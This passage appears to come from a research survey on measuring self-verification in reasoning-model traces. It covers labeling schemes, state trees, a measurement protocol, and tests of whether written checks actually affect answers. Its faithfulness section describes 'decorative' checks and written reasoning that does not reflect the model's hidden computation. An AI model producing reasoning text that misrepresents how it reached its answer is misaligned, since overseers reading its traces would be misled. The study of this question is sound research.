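An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 steps as "check" or "not a check". They agree on 8 checks and 86 other steps, and disagree on 6. Their 94% agreement overstates how well they agree on checks, because most steps are obviously not checks. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 19.7% of steps, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.197, or about 0.70.

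The developers reached an alpha of 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for edges. Alpha's correction for chance matters especially for edges, because most pairs of steps have no edge between them and two people could agree on nearly all of those pairs without effort. Both figures are high, but the developers knew the scheme well and worked from the same division of the text into steps. People new to the scheme who also had to divide the text themselves would probably agree less. The developers disagreed most often about whether a step was reasoning or something else, for example when a sentence both announced the use of a formula and gave the reason for using it.

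Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to label 1,260 traces because labeling them by hand would have taken too long. Against the human labels, the best model for each task had an F1 of 0.865 for nodes but only 0.646 for edges. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the model's edges would be wrong, and it would miss about a third of the real ones. Its edge alpha was 0.68, compared with 0.92 between people. They list "attack" edges, which mark corrections, among the common confusions. For 289 of the traces, they had to use a weaker model, whose F1 for edges was 0.583.

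Lee and colleagues report higher agreement, at 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for edges, from a second test in which a person corrected the model's graphs for 30 traces. But someone who starts from a finished graph is likely to leave doubtful edges alone, and the researchers expect that labeling from scratch would give lower agreement. The choice of labeler also changes the findings somewhat. Among the steps that R1 commented on negatively in its AIME traces, 49% were correct according to the Gemini labels and 63% according to GPT-5.1's. Under both labelers, though, these steps were correct less often than those with positive comments.

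*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler graph. It arranges the partial solutions in a trace as a tree and labels each move between them as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. A verification returns to an earlier partial solution to test it, while a backtrack returns to one to try something else. The "verification rate" is the share of moves that are verifications.

On the 24 Game, the trees and moves that Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted were about 94% similar to human versions. The similarity measures compare only the shape of the tree and how often one type of move follows another, not what the nodes contain, so a high score doesn't show that each verification label is right. On MATH-500, human reviewers judged about 80% of the extracted trees correct.

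### Tracking the state of the solution

All these methods require someone to notice that a step repeats an earlier one, which may be hundreds of lines back. ARBOR, the program that tested switch words, instead detects repeats using a reasoning-state tree, which records the results, open branches and rejected branches at each point of the trace. Li, Wang and colleagues build the tree in two stages. First, a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, assigns each step one of seven operations and writes its content in a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry. Then an ordinary program, the engine, applies the operations to the tree in order.

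| Operation | What the step does | Effect on the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derive | States a new result | Adds a node under the result it depends on |
| Assume | Takes up a hypothesis | Adds a node that opens a branch |
| Verify | Tests a result | Records the verdict on the existing node |
| Prune | Rejects a result or hypothesis | Closes the node and everything below it |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | Marks the node as the answer |
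| Restate | Repeats a result | Notes the repetition on the existing node |
| Meta | Says nothing about the problem | None |

The operation describes what a step appears to do, but the engine determines whether the result is new. A derivation counts as new only if it adds a node. In one trace the model has to make 24 from 2, 2, 3 and 3. At step 50 it tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it, so the engine adds a node and closes it. At step 53 the model tries (2 * 3) * (2 + 3). The text is different, but the calculation and its purpose are the same, so the engine matches the step to the closed node and records a repetition. If the model had done the same calculation for a different subgoal, the engine would have treated it as legitimate reuse. One step can also add several nodes, as when the model proposes 3 × 8, 4 × 6 and 12 + 12 in one sentence.

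Repeated checks are treated similarly. When a result is first checked, the verdict is recorded on its node. A later check of the same result counts as redundant if nothing the result depends on has changed since.

The engine is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same tree. But it can't detect when the language model has misread a step, so its output depends on the accuracy of the first stage. Li, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 89% on all three of their tasks, but they don't count certain confusions as errors. Deriving a fact, restating it from the puzzle and confirming that it holds can count as equivalent if the fact is the same, because the engine attaches them all to the same node. They also accept either label when a bare "Yes" or "So no" is confused between a check and narration.

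These allowances make sense for building a tree, but they leave out some errors that matter when counting checks. Without the allowances, accuracy is 93% on the 24 Game, 90% on ZebraLogic and 81% on PlanBench. The reference labels came mostly from language models, with a person settling disagreements. The method was also developed on these same traces, so its accuracy on new ones could be lower.

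The four researchers who reviewed the switch-word steps also reviewed steps that ARBOR and several simpler methods had flagged for other faults. One of the simpler methods looks for recurring n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). Another, embedding similarity, flags neighboring passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, and post-answer redundancy looks for unneeded text after the first correct answer. Others use a process reward model, which is a language model trained to score the correctness of each step, or token confidence, which is based on the probability that the reasoning model assigned to its own words.

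| Fault | Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| Repetition | Recurring n-grams | 49% | 31% |
| Repetition | Embedding similarity | 62% | 45% |
| Further search or checking after a correct answer | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| Further search or checking after a correct answer | Post-answer redundancy | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
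| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Unsupported deduction | Token confidence | 11% | 11% |

Recall here is measured against the confirmed faults pooled from all the methods' samples, because nobody searched whole traces for faults that every method had missed. Only one expert reviewed each step, so agreement between the experts could not be measured.

ARBOR is clearly better at finding work done after a correct answer, which includes many final-answer checks. The engine tests each answer against the task, so it can detect when the model has already reached a correct one. ARBOR's lead over the process reward model is even larger, but that lead is in finding faulty deductions, so it is little evidence of an ability to distinguish checks from derivations. The comparison also required the reward model to flag the lowest-scored 1–2% of steps in every trace, including traces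 without errors, which would lower its precision.

The tree does no better than embedding similarity at detecting repetition, the fault closest to needless rechecking. This is partly because the reviewers' idea of repetition was broader than ARBOR's. ARBOR does not count a plain restatement as a repetition fault, but one reviewer judged 21 of 45 restatements to be repetition. That reviewer did so for 16 of the 25 restatements of the model's own results, but only 5 of the 20 restatements of the puzzle's givens. Counting the model's restated results as repetition would have raised ARBOR's recall against that reviewer's judgments from 36% to 43%.

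The tree works only for tasks with checkable answers and a finite search space, because the engine has to represent each branch and work out whether it can still succeed. That excludes mathematical proofs and open-ended questions. Li, Wang and colleagues also developed and validated the method only on Qwen3 models, and other model families would need new tuning and validation. Most studies of checking use competition mathematics, for which no such engine exists, so their labels have to come from people or language models.

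### The same two traces under each method

Applying each scheme's written rules by hand to the two invented traces for the remainder problem gives the following results.

| Method | Checks in the deriving trace | Checks in the trying trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list ("wait", "check", "instead") | Steps 3, 6, 9 | Step 8 |
| Schoenfeld-based labels | Steps 6, 9 | Steps 8, 9, and possibly 4 and 6 |
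| Apriel-Reasoner's labels | Step 6, and possibly 9 | Steps 4, 6 |
| ReasoningFlow's edges | Steps 6, 9 | Steps 8, 9 |
| Reasoning-state tree | Steps 6, 9, both first tests | Steps 4, 6 as first tests; step 9 as a repeat |

All the labeling schemes avoid the word list's false hit at step 3 of the deriving trace. They mostly agree on the rest of that trace, except for step 9, which Apriel-Reasoner's labeler could label "other" because step 8 had already established the answer.

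Apriel-Reasoner's labels and ReasoningFlow's edges both give the trying trace a verification share of 2 in 10, but no step counts as verification under both. Two studies could therefore report the same share for this trace while one measured the search for an answer and the other measured the re-examination of that answer.

Steps 4 and 6, which test the candidates 3 and 8, are the hardest to label. Each combines a calculation with a verdict, so the Schoenfeld-based guidebook allows either Implement or Verify. In ReasoningFlow, "Try 3" most naturally counts as an assumption. The scheme's verification pattern excludes tests of assumptions, and refuting an assumption counts as proof by contradiction instead.

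The state tree handles these steps best because it doesn't put them in the same category as step 9. "Try 3" and "Try 8" each add a node, steps 4 and 6 record the first test result for each node, and step 9 tests 8 again when nothing has changed. Step 8 only announces the check, so it leaves the tree unchanged. In this tree, 3 of the 10 steps are checks, and one of them is a repeat. But the tree can't show whether a first test was worth making. Steps 6 and 9 of the deriving trace are both first tests, and the answer would have been the same without them.

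### A protocol for measuring checks

The following procedure combines the most reliable parts of these methods. It needs only labels, and a state tree can be added as a further test where the task allows one.

1. **Fix the sample in advance.** Use the same problems, prompt and token budget for every model, and take several traces per problem. Keep the wrong answers and the traces that ran out of tokens, since those are the traces in which checking could have crowded out a solution.

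2. **Divide the text before labeling it.** Split sentences whose parts do different jobs, and record the number of tokens in each step. Have two people divide a few traces independently, because agreement on labels means less if the boundaries themselves are doubtful.

3. **Mark the first candidate answer.** Look for the first complete answer that the trace asserts. A number that the model only proposes to try, such as the 3 in the trying trace, does not qualify.

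4. **Label each step and record what each check tests.** Use separate labels for derivations, tests of new candidates, checks of existing results, restatements and strategy changes. For every check, note the earlier step that it tests, and include any recalculation that belongs to it. Report the verification share both with and without the tests of new candidates.

5. **Count local and final-answer checks separately.** Within each group, distinguish confirmatory from corrective checks and first tests from repeats. A trace that runs out of tokens before any candidate appears has only local checks, so report such traces in a group of their own.

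6. **Validate the labels against people.** At least two people who did not design the scheme should label the same random sample without seeing the model's labels. The sample should cover every model, task and outcome, and should contain no traces used to write the labeling instructions. Report alpha between the people, and the model's precision and recall for checks alone. If true recall is around 85%, about 200 human-labeled checks are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. If one step in ten is a check, that takes about 2,000 steps, and more if the steps come from only a few traces.

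7. **Correct the totals for labeling errors.** Multiply the model's verification share by its precision and divide by its recall. GPT-4.1's share of 11.0% on the olympiad problems becomes 11.0 × 0.91 / 0.68, or 14.7%, which matches the human figure. The correction works only for traces similar to the validation sample, because precision falls when checks are rarer.

8. **Control for length.** Longer traces contain more steps of every kind, and they also fail more often. Report checks per 100 steps as well as totals, and compare traces of similar length on the same problem. Pooling tasks can also mislead. When Li, Wang and colleagues used ARBOR's fault rates per 100 steps to separate wrong answers from right ones, the AUROC was 0.95 across all three tasks, but knowing only which task a trace came from already gave 0.84. Within single tasks it ranged from 0.92 on the 24 Game to 0.67 on ZebraLogic,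 where the simpler signals together reached 0.75.

9. **Repeat the analysis with another labeler.** Use a model from a different developer, and on puzzles with a finite search space compare the labels with a reasoning-state tree. If the verification share changes but the ranking of models or tasks stays the same, report the ranking and give the share as a range.

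## Does a written check reflect work the model is doing?

Step labels describe the written text. If a trace reads "Let me verify: 8 = 3 × 2 + 2", most labeling schemes count a check, even if the model would have answered 8 whatever that line contained. The share of steps labeled as verification therefore gives no information about faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

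The text and the computation can differ because the text is only part of what the model works with. To choose each token, the model passes everything written so far through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results, called hidden states, also feed into later tokens. A model may settle on 8 in its hidden states before it writes the check, and write the check only because successful traces in its training usually had one at that point.

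A sentence that looks like ordinary calculation can also serve as a check. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, describe a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 12 it decides to recheck. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually gives 19 and exposes the conflict with 20. When the researchers restarted the model 100 times from each sentence, its chance of a correct answer fell steadily through sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13.

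### Removing or altering a step

One way to test whether a step affects the answer is to interrupt the trace just before and just after the step, force an answer each time, and compare the two. This method undervalues early steps, because if the answer also needs a later calculation that the trace hasn't reached, the forced answer will be wrong with or without the early step.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For each sentence they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same as the original, and compare the final answers:

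importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations that include the sentence and in 40% of those that don't, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

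They applied this to 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on ten competition problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. Sentences that make plans or express uncertainty had the most effect on the answer, and sentences labeled as self-checking had less. The analysis left out everything after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer. It therefore excluded checks of settled answers, which would have scored close to zero.

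Some of the influence this result credits to uncertainty may belong to checking, because a sentence labeled as uncertainty can also announce a check. One example is "let me check the hundreds place for 4's again," from a trace about how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The same sentence shows that a check can be influential without being useful. It raised the chance of a later confirming sentence by 43 percentage points, but the count for the hundreds place was already right. The error was in the units place, where the model had counted 48 fours instead of 49, and its answer stayed wrong.

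A check may also have low importance because other checks can replace it. If a model checks a sum three times, removing one check changes little, though removing all three might change a lot. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this with a stricter measure. Reasoning models often restate a removed idea later, so the method compares answers only when the idea is absent from the whole trace.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a test better suited to checks. A confirmatory check should make no difference when the earlier steps are right, so they also measure its effect when those steps are wrong. They slightly change the numbers in the step, in the steps before it, or in both, then make the model answer immediately and record the probability of its original answer. A step's True-Thinking Score is the average absolute size of its effect across two conditions,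 with the earlier steps intact and with them altered. The invented figures below compare two checks with identical wording.

| Earlier steps | Check | Probability of the original answer, check A | Probability of the original answer, check B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.10 |
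| | **Score** | (0 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.25 | (0 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.005 |

Check A could have caught an error in the earlier steps, but they happened to contain none. Check B is decorative, in Zhao and colleagues' term, because it has no effect on the model's answer even when the check is right and the earlier steps are wrong.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, so the problem extends beyond checks, but some checks were decorative too. Zhao and colleagues collected cases where a model ignored a correct check and followed the altered steps to a wrong answer. They then adjusted the check's hidden states in the direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At best, this recovered the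 right answer in about 51% of the cases. In those cases, the model had not used information in the check that it needed to reach the right answer.

The test is strict in that it requires an immediate answer. In the binary-digits trace, the model wrote that 19 conflicted with 20 and then took about twenty sentences to work out which was right. A model that doesn't follow a check immediately might still follow it if it could continue.

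### Evidence that some checks do real work

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* reaches a more favorable conclusion about checks. It tests gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Both models solve about 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort. The researchers found that correcting the models' mistaken checks and corrupting their sound ones affected the accuracy of the final solution. They also traced checking to a small set of "experts", sub-networks that run only on some tokens, and could induce checking by combining the experts' outputs.

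The Hanoi result is compatible with the finding that models ignore some checks. In a puzzle solved move by move, checking one move can decide which move the model tries next. A check of a finished answer has much less remaining work to influence. The result is therefore probably better evidence about checks made during a search than about final-answer checks in mathematics.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified components involved in checking in a model they had trained on Countdown, the number game. Switching off as few as three attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, could disable self-verification. This is strong evidence that the model's verdicts depended on an actual comparison. They chose a model whose traces always have the same structure, which makes the mechanism easier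 to find, but they report similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

There is also good evidence that models use the content of their traces as a whole. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. They cut traces at every tenth of their length, fed each part back, and forced an answer. They repeated the test with substitutes of equal length to rule out effects of length and style.

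| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no trace (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Its own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Its own trace with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, likewise conclude that models work out multi-step arithmetic as they write. Neither result is specific to checks, so a model's answer could depend heavily on its derivations even if the checks that followed had no effect.

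### Reading hidden states

A written check may add little if a model's hidden states already distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states.

1. They cut each trace into chunks at words such as "wait", "double-check" and "verify", and merged chunks so that each contained an intermediate answer.
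2. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked each of these answers right or wrong.
3. They recorded the model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk.
4. They trained the probe to turn that hidden state into a probability that the answer is right.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on GSM8K, but only 0.67 on a set of logic questions. On MATH its probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from actual accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The probe transferred unevenly between datasets, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the logic questions, barely better than guessing. The probe's scores may partly reflect how easy the question is, since answers to easy questions are usually right.

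Zhang and colleagues also report that the probe can predict correctness before the model has written the answer. Its accuracy was 79% at the end of a chunk and 65% a tenth of the way in. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in this data were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at the end of a chunk and more accurate than the probe a tenth of the way in. The AUROC figures are better evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness.

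Finding information in a model's hidden states with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues stopped traces at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. The model wrote 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. When it wasn't stopped, the model kept writing after answers that the probe rated as probably right.

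*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states with the text more directly. At each point in a trace, a probe predicted the model's final answer from its hidden states, and a second language model tried to predict it from the text alone. The gap between the two shows how far the model has settled on an answer without writing it down. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the two predictors improved at almost the same rate. The contrast between the two question sets was weaker in gpt-oss-120b.

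On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave over 90% to one option before R1 had written anything. That confidence did not change while R1 went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe changed its prediction at about the point where R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

Boppana and colleagues then looked at reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking, which overlap with checks. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of steps in those traces and 3.3% in the rest. They conclude that such steps reflect genuine uncertainty. The rates support this as a tendency, but reconsiderations still occur in confident traces, at about half the rate, and a reader cannot tell from the wording which kind of trace one came from.

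The timing is even less clear. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss, reconsiderations tended to come before the shift, and the results changed with the size of the window.

Predicting a model's answer also doesn't show that the model has solved the problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cautions that, in mathematical derivations, a related way of reading a model's layers may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution. A model that favors option B from the start may still need the trace to determine whether B is right.

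### Scoring whole traces

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, score a trace as a whole in two ways. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace after each token k and calculate the probability p(k) that the model would then give its eventual answer. With p(T) as the probability after the full trace of T tokens,

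CIR = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric variant of KL divergence and is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If the model's confidence in its answer is 95% from the first token onward, CIR is 0. If its confidence is 25% for the first half of the trace and 95% for the second, CIR is about 0.15.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outside reader could get the answer from the trace. After the answer is deleted wherever it appears, another model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to solve the problem twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. A trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and SR is the average score over many traces.

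Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a copy trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average. On tasks where either score was high, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. On eight tasks where both scores had been near 0, training on 64 example traces before reinforcement learning raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65.

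These scores can't establish whether the model used a particular check, and checking can distort both of them. Suppose final-answer checks double the length of the trace with a CIR of 0.15, and the probability stays at 95% throughout the added text. CIR drops to about 0.07, although the derivation mattered as much as before. Checks can also raise SR by making a trace sufficient for a reader to recover the answer, even if the model didn't use them. In the remainder problem, deleting the answer from "8 = 3 × 2 + 2" leaves "= 3 × 2 + 2", from which any reader can calculate 8.

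### Links in the text and links in the computation

A graph such as ReasoningFlow's records which earlier step a check appears to test. Bogdan and colleagues offer a way to measure whether the model uses that step. They block all attention from later tokens to one sentence and record how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence.

Lee and colleagues, who developed ReasoningFlow, used these scores to predict the links in their own graphs of QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest steps. The researchers conclude that causal dependencies inside the model do not match the structure of the text.

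The measurement could also be at fault. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training. Their blocking scores agree only weakly with their resampling scores (average rank correlation 0.20). The graphs also contain errors, since a language model drew most of the links. And the comparison covers links of every kind, so it does not show that checks in particular are disconnected from what they appear to test.

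### What a measure taken from text can claim

A textual measure can still describe behavior and predict results. Lee and colleagues found that in the mathematics and science traces of three reasoning models, 78.1% of steps that the model commented on positively were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. These differences can help someone decide which steps to inspect, whether the comments reflect an inner evaluation or merely accompany difficult material. They do not establish that the model doubted the steps with uncertain or negative comments, or that removing the comments would change the answer.

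Whether a check is real or decorative matters more for some claims about crowding out than for others. A decorative check uses as many tokens as a real one, so a verification share measures how many tokens go to checking equally well in both cases. But a decorative check doesn't make the answer safer, and suppressing it should do no harm except to later text that builds on it. Only an experiment on the model can distinguish decorative checks from real ones.

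### Who can see the traces

Probing a model or blocking its attention requires access to its weights, and cutting or resampling a trace requires the ability to restart the model from any point in the text. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss allow all of this, so nearly all the evidence comes from them.

Developers of closed models have released less, and their practice has varied. OpenAI hid o1's traces. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models because their traces were available. By 2026, Pandey and colleagues could get only summaries from the three closed models they tested. None of the studies described so far had full traces from the leading closed models of late 2026. Because access can change with each release, anyone measuring checks in a newer model first needs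 to find out whether the text is the full trace or a summary.

Verification share can be meaningless when it is computed from a summary of the trace. In the deriving trace with thirty extra repetitions of its last check, checks make up 80% of the steps. A summary of that trace might read "Derived n = 8. Confirmed that it meets both conditions." Its verification share is 50%, or 0% if the summary leaves out the second sentence. Words such as "wait" may also disappear, and the summary doesn't show how many tokens a check took or whether it came before the first candidate answer.

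Summaries also make it harder to compare models. Claude's texts in that study were free of hedging far more often than Qwen3 4B's, but Claude may hedge less or its summaries may omit the hedges. Gemini's summaries almost always contained hedges, so summarizing does not affect every model's text in the same way, and no single correction would make the figures comparable.

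## How much of a trace is checking, and how often does it change the answer?

In most full traces that researchers have measured, checks take up well under half of the text, and most checks don't change the result. The figures depend on where counting starts, because a count that begins at the first candidate answer leaves out all earlier checks, which seem to be more numerous and more useful than later ones.

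### After the first candidate answer

Kang and colleagues, who split each trace at its first candidate answer, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from two years of AIME, the easier AMC competition, MATH-500, and Olympiad Bench. They sampled 32 traces for each of the 60 AIME problems but only one for each problem in MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, so 56% of the traces come from AIME.

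To find the candidates, they gave gpt-oss-120b each trace with its lines numbered. The model recorded every line that answered the question or gave a value one trivial step from the answer, such as a number whose last three digits are the answer. Four people reviewed 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94%. Using a different language model or prompt hardly changed where the first candidate appeared. But the reviewers saw only the lines the model had picked, so their review doesn't show how many candidates it missed. If the model missed the first candidate in a trace, the text after that candidate would look shorter than it was.

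They then compared each candidate with the next one in the same trace.

| Change from one candidate to the next | Classification |
| --- | --- |
| Right to right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | Corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right to wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, which includes cases where the model endorsed a wrong answer. Corrective transitions mostly made up less than 2%. Averaged over the five problem sets, the final answer was right 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the first candidate, and the text after the first candidate took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. (Those are the shares in the paper's text. The average token counts in its appendix work out at about 15% to 41%.)

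The corrective rate may understate how useful late checking is. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with six candidates each, for a total of 500 transitions. If eight traces start with a wrong candidate and the model later corrects five of them, only 1% of the transitions are corrective, even though the model fixed most of its wrong answers. The extractor also records restatements, so "n = 8" followed by "The answer is 8" adds a confirmatory transition even though the model checked nothing.

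A better measure is the share of wrong first candidates that the model later corrected. The last column of the table shows this for Qwen3-8B, calculated as the rise in accuracy divided by the share of first candidates that were wrong. The result is net of any right answers the model abandoned.

| Problem set | Tokens up to first candidate | Tokens after it | Share after it | First candidate right | Final answer right | Wrong candidates recovered (net) |
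| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 2,522 | 2,345 | 48% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| AMC | 6,597 | 3,472 | 34% | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 7,492 | 3,326 | 31% | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,723 | 3,676 | 26% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 12,254 | 3,705 | 23% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |

Some of the apparent recovery on MATH-500 probably comes from errors in extracting or marking answers. Only 7.8% of the first candidates there were wrong, and the reviewers rejected about 6% of extracted candidates overall, so many of those wrong candidates could be extraction errors. MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench also have fractions and formulas as answers, which are harder to extract and mark than AIME's whole numbers. On AIME, where the figures are more trustworthy, Qwen3-8B corrected few of the wrong answers it stated.

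In 3 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, final answers were less accurate than first candidate answers. The largest drop was on AMC, from 92.8% to 90.7%, for a small Qwen3 model trained on R1's traces.

### Counting checks throughout the trace

Long and colleagues used GPT-5 to label individual steps, including those before any candidate answer, in traces from four models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems. GPT-5 first marked the steps in which a model explicitly comments on its own reasoning, such as "I should check". These reflective steps often made up about a third of a trace. GPT-5 then sorted them into rechecks of earlier results and rethinks of the strategy. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks were 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, or very roughly 13% to 19% of all steps. The share of text spent on checking is probably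 higher, because recalculation without such a comment does not count as reflective.

About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory. The remaining 5% to 15% is still several times the corrective rate that Kang and colleagues found after the first candidate answer. The two rates have different units, since one counts rechecks and the other counts transitions between candidates, some of which involve no checking. But we would expect this gap if checks of intermediate results find more errors than checks of finished answers.

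A pilot experiment in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) found much more checking. In traces from four reasoning models, verification and revision far outnumbered other operations, such as breaking a problem into parts or deducing one fact from another. Over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was right.

This is the best support for the claim that checks fill most of a trace, but it is weaker than it looks. The number of operations is a poor measure of length, since ten one-line checks outnumber a single page-long deduction. Han and colleagues also combine checks with revisions, even though a revision can produce a new result. Their figure for unchanged correctness includes revisions that replace one wrong answer with another, so it overstates how often the answer stayed the same.

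### Why easier problems seem to draw more checking

Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues both conclude that models reflect more on easier problems. In all four models Long and colleagues tested, reflective steps made up a larger share of the trace on MATH-500 than on any harder set. In all eight models Kang and colleagues tested, the share of tokens after the first candidate answer was also higher on MATH-500 than on AIME.

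All eight models wrote more tokens after the first candidate answer on AIME than on MATH-500, even though late checking takes up a smaller share of the trace on hard problems. The share falls because deriving the answer takes much more text. For Qwen3-8B, the text before the first candidate was 4.9 times as long on AIME 2025 as on MATH-500, while the text after it was 1.6 times as long.

Oddly, six of the eight models stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, than on AIME. Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and about 4 on AIME. It seems to have returned to its answers on easy problems more often, but more briefly each time.

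Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, provide counts by difficulty within a single collection of problems. GPT-4o-mini sorted each paragraph of a trace into one of 13 types, and the researchers grouped verification and final conclusions as "evaluative" steps. To find where the model first had the right answer, they stopped the trace after every paragraph and forced it to answer. The table gives averages for MATH problems that the model eventually got right. (The number of traces suggests that the model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.)

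| Difficulty level | Evaluative steps before the first correct answer | Evaluative steps after it | After ÷ before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 0.25 | 10.31 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 11.97 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 16.47 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 17.46 | 7.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 4.38 | 19.62 | 4.5 |

Evaluative steps become more common with difficulty both before and after the first correct answer, and their total more than doubles, from 10.6 to 24.0. The ratio in the last column falls steeply because the number before the answer starts near zero and grows much faster than the number after it.

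The forced answers also inflate the ratio. On an easy problem, a model may guess the right answer before writing any derivation. Everything it writes from then on counts as "after the first correct answer", including local checks made while working out the solution. So the ratio of 41 does not mean the model checked a finished answer 41 times for every earlier check.

Checking does not always take a smaller share of the trace on harder problems. Yan and colleagues searched traces on grade-school problems for reflection phrases, and a larger share of steps contained one on hard questions than on easy ones. Some of that difference may not be checking, because the list of phrases includes "alternatively" and hard questions probably lead to more changes of strategy.

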